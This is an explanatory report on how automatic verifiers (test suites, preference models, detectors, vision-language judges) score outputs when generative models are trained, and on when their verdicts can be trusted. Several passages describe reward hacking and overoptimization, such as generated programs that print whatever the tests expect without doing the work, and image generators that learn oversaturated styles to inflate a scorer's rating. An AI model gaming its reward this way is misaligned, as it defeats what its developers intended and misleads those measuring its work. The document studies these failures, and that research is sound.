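# Automatic verifiers in generative model training: when they can guide and when they can stand for the truth

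## What verifiers do in training, and what it means to treat their verdict as the truth

A generative model is a program that has learned from many examples to produce new images, video, audio, text or code on request. Learning from examples makes its outputs resemble the training data, whether or not anyone would want them. Developers therefore usually add a stage in which the model, or generator, produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. People could do the scoring, but there are too many outputs for this to be practical. The company DeepSeek trained a mathematics model this way on a set of about 144,000 questions, generating 64 answers to each question it used (*DeepSeekMath*, 2024). One pass through the set would produce about 9.2 million answers to score.

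So verifiers do most of the marking. A verifier is any automatic procedure that scores, accepts or rejects an output. Some verifiers are ordinary programs, such as a suite of software tests or a proof checker, and others are learned models. A verifier only approximates the true objective, which is what the designers want.

When someone asks an image generator for three red cups on a wooden table, the true objective is a picture that this person would be glad to have, with the right number of cups in the right colour and nothing ugly or impossible about it. A typical verifier for this task is a preference model, a neural network trained on many human choices between pairs of images to predict which image people would pick. It gives each image a numerical score, but it may score an attractive picture with four cups at least as high as a dull one with three.

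The verifier looks more solid for code. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes building programming tasks from changes that developers have already made to public software. The pipeline splits each change into the fix and its tests, and returns the software to its state before the fix. The generator then has to repair the bug, and a script runs the tests and reports pass or fail. Before using a script, the team checks that it fails on the broken software and passes on the repaired one. That check is sensible but weak, because it only shows that the tests can tell those two versions apart, and a generator will write many others. The team found tests that required a spelling mistake from the original code in the expected output, so a correct repair would fail. The team considers every verifier a proxy for human intent.

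### How a score reaches the generator

The simplest use of a verdict is as a filter. Developers sample many outputs, keep the ones the verifier accepts, and continue training the generator on them, which is called fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* compares drawing all the samples from the initial model with drawing them from the current generator. The two methods did about equally well early on, but sampling from the current generator did clearly better later, when the generator differed more from the initial model. Both methods are limited because they reinforce every accepted output equally and make no use of the rejected ones.

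Best-of-n selection draws n outputs for the same request and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. The generator doesn't change unless developers then train it on the selected outputs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, treat selecting outputs this way, filtering training data and reinforcement learning as the three main uses of a learned scorer for language models.

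Image generators can be trained more directly. If the scorer is a neural network, we can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the score, and from that how changing each of the generator's weights would affect it. Training can then use this gradient to adjust the weights so that the score rises, without having to compare many images. This method doesn't work with a pass-or-fail test on a program, which has no such gradient.

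Reinforcement learning needs no slope, only scores. The generator (in this setting also called the policy) tries several outputs, and training raises the probability of those that did well and lowers that of the others. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced. It samples a group of outputs for one prompt and gives output i, with reward r_i, the advantage

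A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards in that group. Suppose the generator writes four repairs for one bug and only the first passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation about 0.43, so the passing repair gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Had two passed, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing.

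*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation is small for those prompts. With graded scores, the division also discards the size of the differences. Four images that score 6.1, 6.0, 6.0 and 5.9 get the same advantages as four that score 9, 6, 6 and 3, so a gap well inside the scorer's margin of error can change the generator as much as a real one.

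GRPO in its original form also penalises the generator for moving away from a reference copy. The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here, it measures how much more probable the generator's outputs are under its new weights than under the reference copy, averaged on a logarithmic scale. If a generator now always gives one answer that the reference copy gave once in a hundred tries, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. DeepSeek subtracted 0.04 times the divergence from the quantity that training maximises. The penalty discourages large departures from the reference whether they make the outputs better or worse. Many implementations now leave it out, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

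### Two kinds of error, and one number for both

A verifier's false positive rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of good outputs it rejects. The Youden index, J, combines these rates as the share of good outputs accepted minus the share of bad outputs accepted. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts outputs at random.

This difference turns up in the mathematics of training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, give the derivation. Suppose the verifier's mistakes depend on nothing except whether the output is good. With 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones accepted, a good output earns 0.9 on average and a bad one 0.1. Subtracting the group's mean removes the 0.1 that both share. What remains is the gap between them, 0.8, which is J. Errors of this random kind therefore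 shrink the training signal without turning it round, as long as J stays above zero. (The scaling is exact when the algorithm subtracts only the mean; dividing by the standard deviation brings in another factor.)

This supposition matters because many verifier errors depend on a feature of the output, such as its format or a particular phrase, and a generator can learn to produce that feature. Gupta and Joshi call such a false positive exploitable when the generator can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

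### Guidance and ground truth

We can use a verifier's verdict as guidance or as ground truth. When we use it as guidance, the score sets the direction of training, and something else, perhaps a panel of people or a stricter test, later determines whether the result is good. When we use it as ground truth, we take the verdict as the final answer on whether an output is good. Guidance only has to point training in the right direction on average, while ground truth has to be right every time someone relies on it.

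The same verifier can be good enough to guide training but far too unreliable for its verdicts to be treated as the truth, depending partly on the generator. Here the earlier verifier, with J = 0.8, judges 1,000 outputs from a fairly competent generator and 1,000 from a poor one.

| | 20% of outputs are good | 2% of outputs are good |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
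| Bad outputs accepted | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are good | 69% | 16% |
| Share of rejected outputs that are bad | 97% | 99.8% |

The verifier is equally accurate in both columns, accepting nearly all the good outputs and a tenth of the bad ones. But the second column has so many bad outputs that the bad ones it accepts outnumber the good ones, so an accepted output is probably bad. A rejection there is almost certainly correct, so a rejection can be treated as fact when an acceptance can't.

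The verifier can still guide training in both columns, because a good output earns 0.8 more than a bad one on average, whatever the mix. Before any division by the standard deviation, the training signal is proportional to J × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of good outputs, so it is about eight times weaker at 2% than at 20%. Progress is slower and noisier at 2%, but still in the right direction.

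The gains from such guidance compound when filtering is repeated. In an idealised case, fine-tuning makes the generator reproduce exactly the mix of outputs that the verifier accepted. The verifier passes good outputs at nine times the rate of bad ones, so each round multiplies the odds of a good output by nine. The share of good outputs rises from 2% to 16% after one round, 62% after two and 94% after three. The generator improves in the first round even though five in six of its training examples are bad.

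The result changes if the verifier wrongly accepts only one kind of bad output, such as a program that prints whatever the tests expect without doing the work. If this kind makes up a tenth of the bad outputs and always passes, while every other bad output fails, J is still 0.8. In the first round, 16% of accepted outputs are good, as before, but the share falls to 14% in the second round and 13% in the third. This happens because the only bad outputs left after the first round are ones that always pass, while good outputs pass only nine times in ten. Measuring J on the original mix would not have distinguished the two verifiers. A verifier used for guidance therefore has to be right on average over the outputs that training moves towards, as well as those it starts from.

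Best-of-n selection has a similar problem even when errors are random. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for a system that submits one accepted output chosen at random. The chance that the submitted output is good equals the chance that the verifier accepts at least one output, times the share of accepted outputs that are good. Drawing more samples raises the first factor towards 1 but doesn't change the second, which therefore sets a ceiling on the result. With the poor generator above, 100 samples contain at least one good output 87% of the time, but the submitted output is good only 16% of the time. If the verifier gives graded scores and the system submits the top-scoring output, the ceiling is instead the accuracy at the very top of the scale, which may be higher or lower.

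Real code shows the same pattern. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write programs until one passed the tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and then ran a much larger test suite on the programs that had passed. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. For some models, the programs that passed were less accurate than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so those models could not match it however many times they retried. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and for a weak model it could be zero. Weaker models write fewer correct programs to begin with, which would produce some of this effect by itself, but that is probably not the whole explanation, since a subset of problems with poor tests produced much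 of the effect.

J can also change with the generator. On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that pass the tests rises as the generator gets more capable. This is compatible with the earlier finding because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, though each is more likely to pass. A J measured on an older generator may therefore not apply to a newer one.

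Stroebl and colleagues could see the problem only because they had a second, stricter test suite. If they had used HumanEval's own tests both to choose the programs and to grade them, every chosen program would have counted as correct. This is usually how a verifier's score comes to be treated as the truth without anyone deciding that it should be. Researchers use the score to guide training, then report the same score as evidence that the training worked.

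### When a measure becomes a target

The general worry is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. The mildest, which they call regressional, requires only noise. If a score is quality plus random error, the outputs with the highest scores have both high quality and lucky errors. When quality and error have equal spread, we should expect only half of an output's lead over the average score to reflect quality. This happens with any inexact measure, although picking the higher score still helps. The extremal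 kind is worse. Optimisation pushes outputs so far from ordinary cases that the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds. A preference model trained only on ordinary pictures is vulnerable to this. In the causal kind, intervening breaks the link between score and quality, as when a teacher changes the grades and nobody learns more. In the adversarial kind, another agent with its own goals games the measure.

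Whether heavy optimisation of a measure is useless or harmful depends on the measure's rare large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when the gap between measure and goal has a long tail, so that huge overestimates are uncommon but not negligible, optimising the measure heavily can worsen results on the goal. When this happens in training, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

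Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy reward is safe from hacking. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because it never reverses a true ranking even though it omits the kitchen.

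When the set of policies includes every random mixture of actions, as it does for a generator that samples its outputs, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Roughly, this is because a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action. Outside those two cases, some small change in behaviour will raise one reward and lower the other, and random mixing makes every small change possible.

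Taken literally, this definition makes nearly every verifier in use hackable, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict. It ignores how large the loss is, and it counts reversals that no training run would ever encounter, so a hackable proxy need not lead to any hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict test that starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This is closer to what a developer would want to know, but applying it requires an independent way to measure the true reward.

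Despite the strictness, Skalse and colleagues see a practical use for learned rewards as "auxiliaries to policy learning", though not as a substitute for a specification. In their view, a learned reward can help train a policy in a controlled setting, but somebody should validate the policy before deploying it.

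## How images, video and audio are scored automatically

Developers can't test a picture or a recording by running it, as they can a program, so most verifiers for media are scorers, which return a graded number instead of a pass or a fail. Nearly all of them use neural networks that turn an image or a sound into a list of numbers, called its features. Some scorers compare these features with real photographs or the words of the prompt, and others use them to predict what people would like. The faults a scorer can detect depend largely on what it compares or predicts.

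### Distances between sets of outputs

Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. An image-classifying network called Inception converts every image into features. FID then summarises each set by the mean of its features, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. With r for the real images and g for the generated ones, the distance is

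FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. If there were only one feature, with standard deviation σ, the formula would reduce to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)². A generator with the right average but only half the spread of the real images, say 0.5 against 1, would then have a distance of 0.25. FID can therefore register a lack of variety even when every single image looks fine.

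Fréchet Audio Distance compares generated clips with a reference collection of recordings by applying the same formula to features from a network trained on sound.

Neither distance takes the prompt into account. Shuffling the images among the prompts, for example, wouldn't change FID. FID also scores a whole set of images, so it can't give each one its own reward. And because Inception learned its features by classifying ImageNet photographs, FID gives more weight to features that helped with that task.

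*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) compared FID with human preferences on images that nine models made from captions of everyday photographs. The correlation was −0.90, so the models with the best FID scores were mostly the ones people liked least. Part of the explanation is probably guidance, a setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more strongly. High guidance worsened FID, but people usually found the results more pleasing. Nine models are too few to show that FID always ranks models in the opposite order to people, but the result does show that resembling ordinary photographs and pleasing people are different goals.

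### Similarity between an image and its prompt

CLIPScore does use the prompt. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, trained on captioned pictures so that an image and its own caption get similar features. If t is the list of features for the prompt and v the list for the image, CLIPScore is based on the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (t · v) / (|t| |v|)

CLIP can score each output without reference images. But it compresses the whole prompt into a single list of numbers, which may hardly change when "left of" becomes "right of" or "two" becomes "three".

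*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) compared CLIPScore with human judgment on 1,200 images, 400 each from the generators Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL and from a collection of web images. Five people described each image, and the researchers used the descriptions to determine whether it matched its prompt. CLIPScore agreed with the annotators 80% of the time, compared with 88% agreement between pairs of annotators.

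That figure favours CLIPScore, because the researchers used whichever cut-off between right and wrong worked best for each type of prompt. CLIPScore did slightly better than their own object-detection method on prompts for one object or one colour, but 22 percentage points worse on prompts for a specific number of objects.

### Preference models

Most preference models use the Bradley–Terry model. For two images made from the same prompt, it gives image A a score r_A and image B a score r_B, and sets the probability that a person prefers A at

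P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every image for a given prompt wouldn't change these probabilities. An image that scores 9 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an image that scores 7 on another.

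Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same formula with different units:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(R_A − R_B)/400)

One unit of r equals about 174 Elo points. A model rated 69 points higher should win about 60% of comparisons, because 1/(1 + 10^(−69/400)) is about 0.60.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev against several automatic scores at once. They then entered it on Arena, a public leaderboard where people choose between two images without knowing which models made them. The original model was rated 1,133 ± 14 and the trained model 1,202 ± 13. If those margins are independent, the gap is 69 ± 19 points, which gives the trained model a win rate between 57% and 62%. That is a real improvement, although the original model would still win about four comparisons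 in ten.

Four preference models appear again and again in work on image generators, and they differ mostly in whose choices they learned from.

- ImageReward learned from trained annotators. According to *ImageReward* (2023), they rated images for fidelity, harmlessness and match with the prompt before ranking them, which produced 136,892 compared pairs.
- PickScore learned from more than half a million choices by users of a free web app, who were judging images for prompts they had written themselves. Kirstain and colleagues built it by adjusting CLIP, and it treats a tie as half a win for each image.
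- HPSv2 also adjusts CLIP, using about 798,000 choices by annotators.
- HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a larger model that handles text and images together. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, trained it on a dataset with newer generators and high-quality real photographs.

HPSv3 also predicts a range for each image's score instead of a single number, which makes its preference less confident when the score is uncertain. This added only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on HPSv3's own test set, while replacing CLIP with the larger model added about 13 points.

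The table gives each scorer's accuracy, the percentage of pairs where it gave the higher score to the image that people preferred. Ma and colleagues measured the first four columns. The last column comes from *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested the preference models on GenAI-Bench, a separate collection of human votes.

| Scorer | ImageReward test set | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench |
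|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 | not tested |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 | 63.4 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 | 70.0 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 67.6 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 | 71.0 |

A scorer's accuracy depends heavily on which generator made the images. HPDv2's images come from generators up to Stable Diffusion 2.0, while HPDv3 adds much newer ones such as FLUX. PickScore and HPSv2 are both at least 14 points less accurate on HPDv3 than on HPDv2, and CLIP does slightly worse than chance on HPDv3.

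Scorers also do well on test sets that resemble their training data. HPSv3 leads PickScore by 11 points on test pairs from HPDv3, the dataset that also supplied HPSv3's training pairs. Its lead is 1 point on GenAI-Bench, which neither scorer was trained on. The 1-point lead is probably a better guide to how much HPSv3 would help on images from a new generator.

Preference models are much better at ranking generators than at ranking single images. When Ma and colleagues averaged scores over many prompts, HPSv3's ranking of the generators correlated at 0.94 with the human ranking, compared with 0.30 for CLIP's. Averaging partly cancels the errors on individual images. The ranking was also fairly easy, because the generators' average scores ranged from −0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 10.55 for Kolors. The top two, Kolors and FLUX, were only 0.12 apart.

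Preference models are particularly weak at checking for requested content. Ban and colleagues trained their own on about 5 million Arena votes and still found that such scores mostly don't reflect whether every requested object is present. People comparing two images tend to respond to the overall look, so their votes contain little information about whether an object such as a spoon is missing.

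Automatic scorers are also weak at detecting distorted anatomy and impossible objects. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of images in which only one image had a visible defect of this kind. The HPS preference model scored the image without the defect higher in 108 pairs and lower in 94, which is barely better than chance. ImageReward scored it higher in 68% of pairs, counting ties as half.

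### How often people agree with one another

An accuracy of 70% is slightly better than people managed on the same task. Kirstain and colleagues asked human experts, who were friends and colleagues of theirs, to predict which image the app's users had preferred. The experts scored 68.0% and PickScore scored 70.5%. Guessing would have scored 56.8%, because the marking gave partial credit for ties. The researchers call PickScore's performance superhuman, but they add that the experts didn't know what each user had in mind when writing the prompt. The users themselves would presumably do better.

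A scorer can also beat a person at this task for a statistical reason. Suppose that 60% of people prefer image A to image B. Two people chosen at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but a scorer that always picks the majority's favourite will agree with a random person 60% of the time. Its advantage comes from never picking the minority's favourite, so it doesn't need to detect anything in the images that people miss. No scorer could do better than 60% on this pair, because 40% of people prefer the other image.

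Annotators disagree on many pairs. Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 59.9% among HPDv2's annotators and 76.5% among HPDv3's, who had to pass a test before taking part. Apart from choices made by Midjourney users, HPSv3 was trained only on pairs with more than 95% annotator agreement, so its training data included few pairs that people disagree on.

People's ratings of the same image vary too. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), three people rated each image on a five-point scale. All three gave the same rating for about a quarter of the images, and their ratings were within one point of each other for about 85%. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) asked people to compare whole sets of images and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.57 and 0.58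 for two collections of prompts based on photograph captions, and 0.33 for a third collection.

*Human Preference Score v2* (2023) found that annotators agree less when the two images come from models of similar quality. The images in a GRPO group are often very alike, and *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that scorers such as HPSv2 often give such images almost identical scores. GRPO therefore exaggerates small gaps in score in the same comparisons where people are least sure.

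### Detectors, text readers and checklists

Instead of asking whether an image is good, we can ask whether it contains what the prompt requested. GenEval does this for simple prompts that software builds from templates, such as "a photo of three clocks". An object detector searches the image for 80 kinds of everyday object, marks where each one is and reports how confident it is. The remaining checks are short calculations:

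- For a number, GenEval counts the detected objects and requires an exact match. It counts only objects with a confidence of at least 0.9, up from the usual 0.3, because the detector otherwise reports too many doubtful ones.
- For a position, it compares the centres of the two objects and requires a minimum distance between them.
- For a colour, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey and has CLIP choose among the names of basic colours.

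GenEval passes an image only if it meets every requirement, and reports why an image fails, such as a missing object or a wrong colour. On the 1,200 images described earlier, its verdicts matched human judgments 83% of the time, while people agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time.

Those figures are for generators from 2023 and may not hold for newer ones. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had rejected and judged 190 of them correct.

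Ghosh and colleagues found three typical causes of error. The detector can merge overlapping objects of the same kind into one, and it makes mistakes on clip art because it was trained on photographs. If an object has a hole, the background showing through can cause an error in the colour check.

The method also checks only what the prompt mentions, so it can miss a fifth leg on a dog that is still easy to recognise as a dog. On the 202 pairs from Hong and colleagues, the object detector Grounding DINO gave both images the same score 143 times.

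Text-recognition software can check writing in an image in a similar way. It reads the letters and counts how many changes would turn them into the requested text. If a shop sign should read "OPEN" and the software reads "OPFN", one letter in four is wrong, so a simple score would be 0.75. This score does not measure whether the lettering suits the sign.

Templates and detectors can't cover most of what people ask for, so newer methods turn the prompt into a checklist. Ban and colleagues used a language model to break 10,000 prompts into about 182,000 yes-or-no questions, roughly 18 per prompt. The questions form a tree, so a question about whether a hat is blue applies only if there is a hat. A vision-language model, which takes both text and images as input, then answers the applicable questions about the picture. The score is the share of those questions answered yes. A second list covers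 things that shouldn't be in the picture.

Wang and colleagues built UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts with one to five explicit points each. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each image against the points for its prompt. Checklists can cover style, actions and logical relations, which GenEval's detector can't handle. However, the questions may misrepresent the prompt, and the answers may be wrong. Ban and colleagues acknowledge that no human annotators audited their questions.

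### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can also judge the image as a whole. Developers give it the prompt, the image and some instructions, and it returns a score or picks the better of two images. Such judges are the most flexible of these scorers because developers can write any criterion into the instructions.

Agreement with people is still moderate, even for a very capable model. *PixelBench* (2026) tests how well language models draw pixel art, and uses GPT-6 Astra as its judge. The judge gives each artwork a whole number from 0 to 100 without seeing the others. For each task the researchers compared its twelve scores with the average human ranking, using Kendall's tau:

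tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The average tau was 0.528. Twelve artworks make 66 pairs, so if we ignore ties, the judge ordered about 50 of them as people did and 16 the opposite way. Showing it a reference image for the task raised tau to 0.557, but the confidence intervals overlap. HPSv3's much higher tau of 0.82 is not directly comparable, because it comes from ranking image generators by averages over many images, while *PixelBench* compares single artworks.

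Two judges can also disagree about the same images. Ban and colleagues trained the image generator Ideogram 4 with an existing method, then had two AI models judge the trained version's images against the original's. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the trained version 40% of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 58% of the time, so whether the training seemed to help depended on the judge. When the researchers used their own training method, both judges chose the trained version more often than the original, at 55% and 62%.

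On ordinary preferences, judges have little advantage over preference models. In tests by Liu, Yang and colleagues, UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained to assess images, reached 72.4% on GenAI-Bench, just above HPSv3. A version that writes out its reasoning before judging reached 70.9%. The two families also overlap, since HPSv3 is built on a vision-language model. Smaller specialised judges may do better in future. *DynEval* (2026) reports a higher overall correlation with human judgements than existing evaluators across 11 benchmarks, though its developers made the comparison themselves.

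### Video and audio

Video also has to be scored on how it changes over time. VBench, a widely used suite, divides video quality into dimensions and measures them with different tools. It compares features from one frame to the next to check that a person or object keeps its appearance. It checks that motion is smooth by testing whether frames can be predicted from the ones on either side. It also measures how far things move across the picture.

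These measures have to be used together. A still photograph held on screen for five seconds would score almost perfectly on constancy and smoothness and would fail only on movement. Even together, the three measures don't test whether motion is physically plausible, so a video of a ball rolling smoothly uphill by itself would pass all of them.

Learned scorers for video work like image preference models but often score different qualities separately. *Omni-Reward* (2025) cites VideoGen-RewardBench as a suitable test of these scorers. It covers visual quality, motion quality and match with the text. Separate scores are useful because these qualities can conflict. For example, a generator can often produce cleaner frames by having less happen in the video.

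For speech, the most checkable question is whether the words are right. Software transcribes the recording and compares the transcript with the intended text. The word error rate is

WER = (substituted words + missing words + added words) / words in the intended text

If the text is "turn left at the bridge" and the transcript reads "turn left at bridge", one word in five is wrong, so the word error rate is 20%. The error may come from the transcription software rather than the voice. A flat, robotic voice can also get a perfect score, because the software only needs to recognise the words.

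Listening-quality predictors are networks trained to estimate a clip's mean opinion score from the audio alone. This score is the average rating, from 1 to 5, that people give the clip in a standard listening test. A predictor can give a high score to a pleasant voice reading the wrong sentence, so developers also need a transcript check. People's ratings also depend on the other clips in the test. A voice that received a 4 among the crude synthetic voices of a few years ago might receive a 3 among today's, but a predictor trained on the older ratings would still give it a 4.

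Music has no intended transcript, so there is less to check automatically. Developers use Fréchet Audio Distance to score whole collections of clips, audio versions of CLIP to score how well a clip matches its description, and other models to predict how much listeners would enjoy a clip or how well produced it sounds.

### One prompt, three scorers

Suppose someone asks for "two red cups left of a dog". A check built from GenEval's tools has to count the cups, find the dog, and identify the colour and position of each cup, which makes six steps. If each step is correct 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a perfect picture passes only 74% of the time (0.95 to the sixth power). A checklist that awards the share of requirements met would penalise a single error less, but it would also give five-sixths of the marks to a picture in which one of the cups is blue.

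The table shows what a detector check, a preference model and a judge might each do with four possible pictures.

| Picture | Detector check | Preference model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but one cup partly hides the other | May count one cup and reject it | Probably scores it on its looks | Probably accepts it |
| Three red cups in beautiful light | Rejects it if it detects all three | May score it very highly | Rejects it if it counts correctly |
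| Correct layout, but the dog has five legs | Accepts it | May not lower the score | May notice, especially if asked about anatomy |
| Correct, but the table shows through the cup handles | May misread the colour | Probably unaffected | Probably accepts it |

The detector's mistakes mostly come from the geometry of the scene, while the preference model's come from scoring the picture's overall appeal, with only a small part of the score depending on whether it matches the request. The judge can in principle catch every fault in the table, but it might miscount or confuse left and right, and its answer may change with the wording of its instructions.

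The prompt is also ambiguous, because if the dog faces the viewer, the dog's own left is on the right of the picture. GenEval's tools always use the viewer's left, but a judge or a person could reasonably use either.

### What a program can settle

A program can read some properties directly from a media file without interpretation, such as a video's duration, an image's width in pixels or a recording's peak volume. The results are correct by definition, so they can serve as ground truth.

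The number of cups, their colours and the spelling of a sign also have definite answers in most pictures, but a program has to recognise the objects or letters before it can check them. That recognition can be wrong, especially on unfamiliar styles, even though the arithmetic that follows is exact. People don't always agree on the answers either, and annotators disagreed with each other 12% of the time even on GenEval's very simple prompts.

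Composition, style, the warmth of a voice and the appeal of a tune depend on taste. A scorer can predict how a group of people will judge them, but there is often no fact beyond those judgments that would make the minority wrong.

Deciding which questions belong to which category can also take judgment. Ban and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a country road in an Impressionist style, where adding a woman or some flowers is a legitimate artistic choice. In a product photograph, an extra object might ruin the image. They had a language model decide which prompts called for strict adherence, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 89.5% of the 400 prompts they labelled without seeing its answers.

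## What happens when training maximises a score for images or video

Guiding training is a harder test for a scorer than judging existing images, because the generator learns to produce whatever the scorer rates highly, including images unlike any in the scorer's training data. At first, the score and the true quality usually rise together. If training continues long enough, the score often keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

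### A controlled experiment with text

The classic measurement of overoptimization comes from language models. Tracking true quality with human judges is expensive because it takes many judgments at many points in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a large learned scorer, which they called the gold scorer, and defined its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy scorers on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

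They measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original by d, the square root of the KL divergence between them. With the original model's average score set to zero, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n selection: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

The number a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Both values depend on the method and the proxy.

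For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence depends only on the number of samples, n: KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score is d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = 2, where its slope, 1 − 0.5d, is zero. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 samples.

| Samples (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
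| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, ten samples give 83% of the best possible gain, and increasing the number to 1,000 sacrifices very little of that best gain. By 60,000 samples, a third of it is lost, even though the proxy's scores for the selected answers keep rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted their results for up to 60,000.

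Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from the original for a similar gain, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of overoptimization under both methods. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores.

The regressional kind of Goodhart's law can't explain the decline, because the gold score would still rise if the proxies' errors were independent and normally distributed. So the errors must have been larger or more systematic among the answers that optimisation favoured.

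Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise more. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

The gold scorer belonged to the same family of networks as the proxies, so human ratings might start to fall earlier or later than these curves suggest. Researchers have since found the same rise and fall in image generators, often by checking the outputs with a scorer that wasn't used in training. Images also make it easier to see how the generator raises its score.

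### How image generators raise their scores

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, with four rewards: the preference model HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. They tracked several other scorers during each run.

| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical images |
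|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic quality | Presence of requested objects, match with prompt | Vivid, oversaturated colours |
| Grounding DINO | Its own | Human preference, aesthetic and technical quality | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| Prompt-matching model | Its own | Human preference, aesthetic and technical quality | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both, more moderately | No clear collapse | Still oversaturated |

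Three other scores, including PickScore, didn't rise consistently under any of the rewards. The runs lasted about 3,000 steps, but the scores of the HPS model began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

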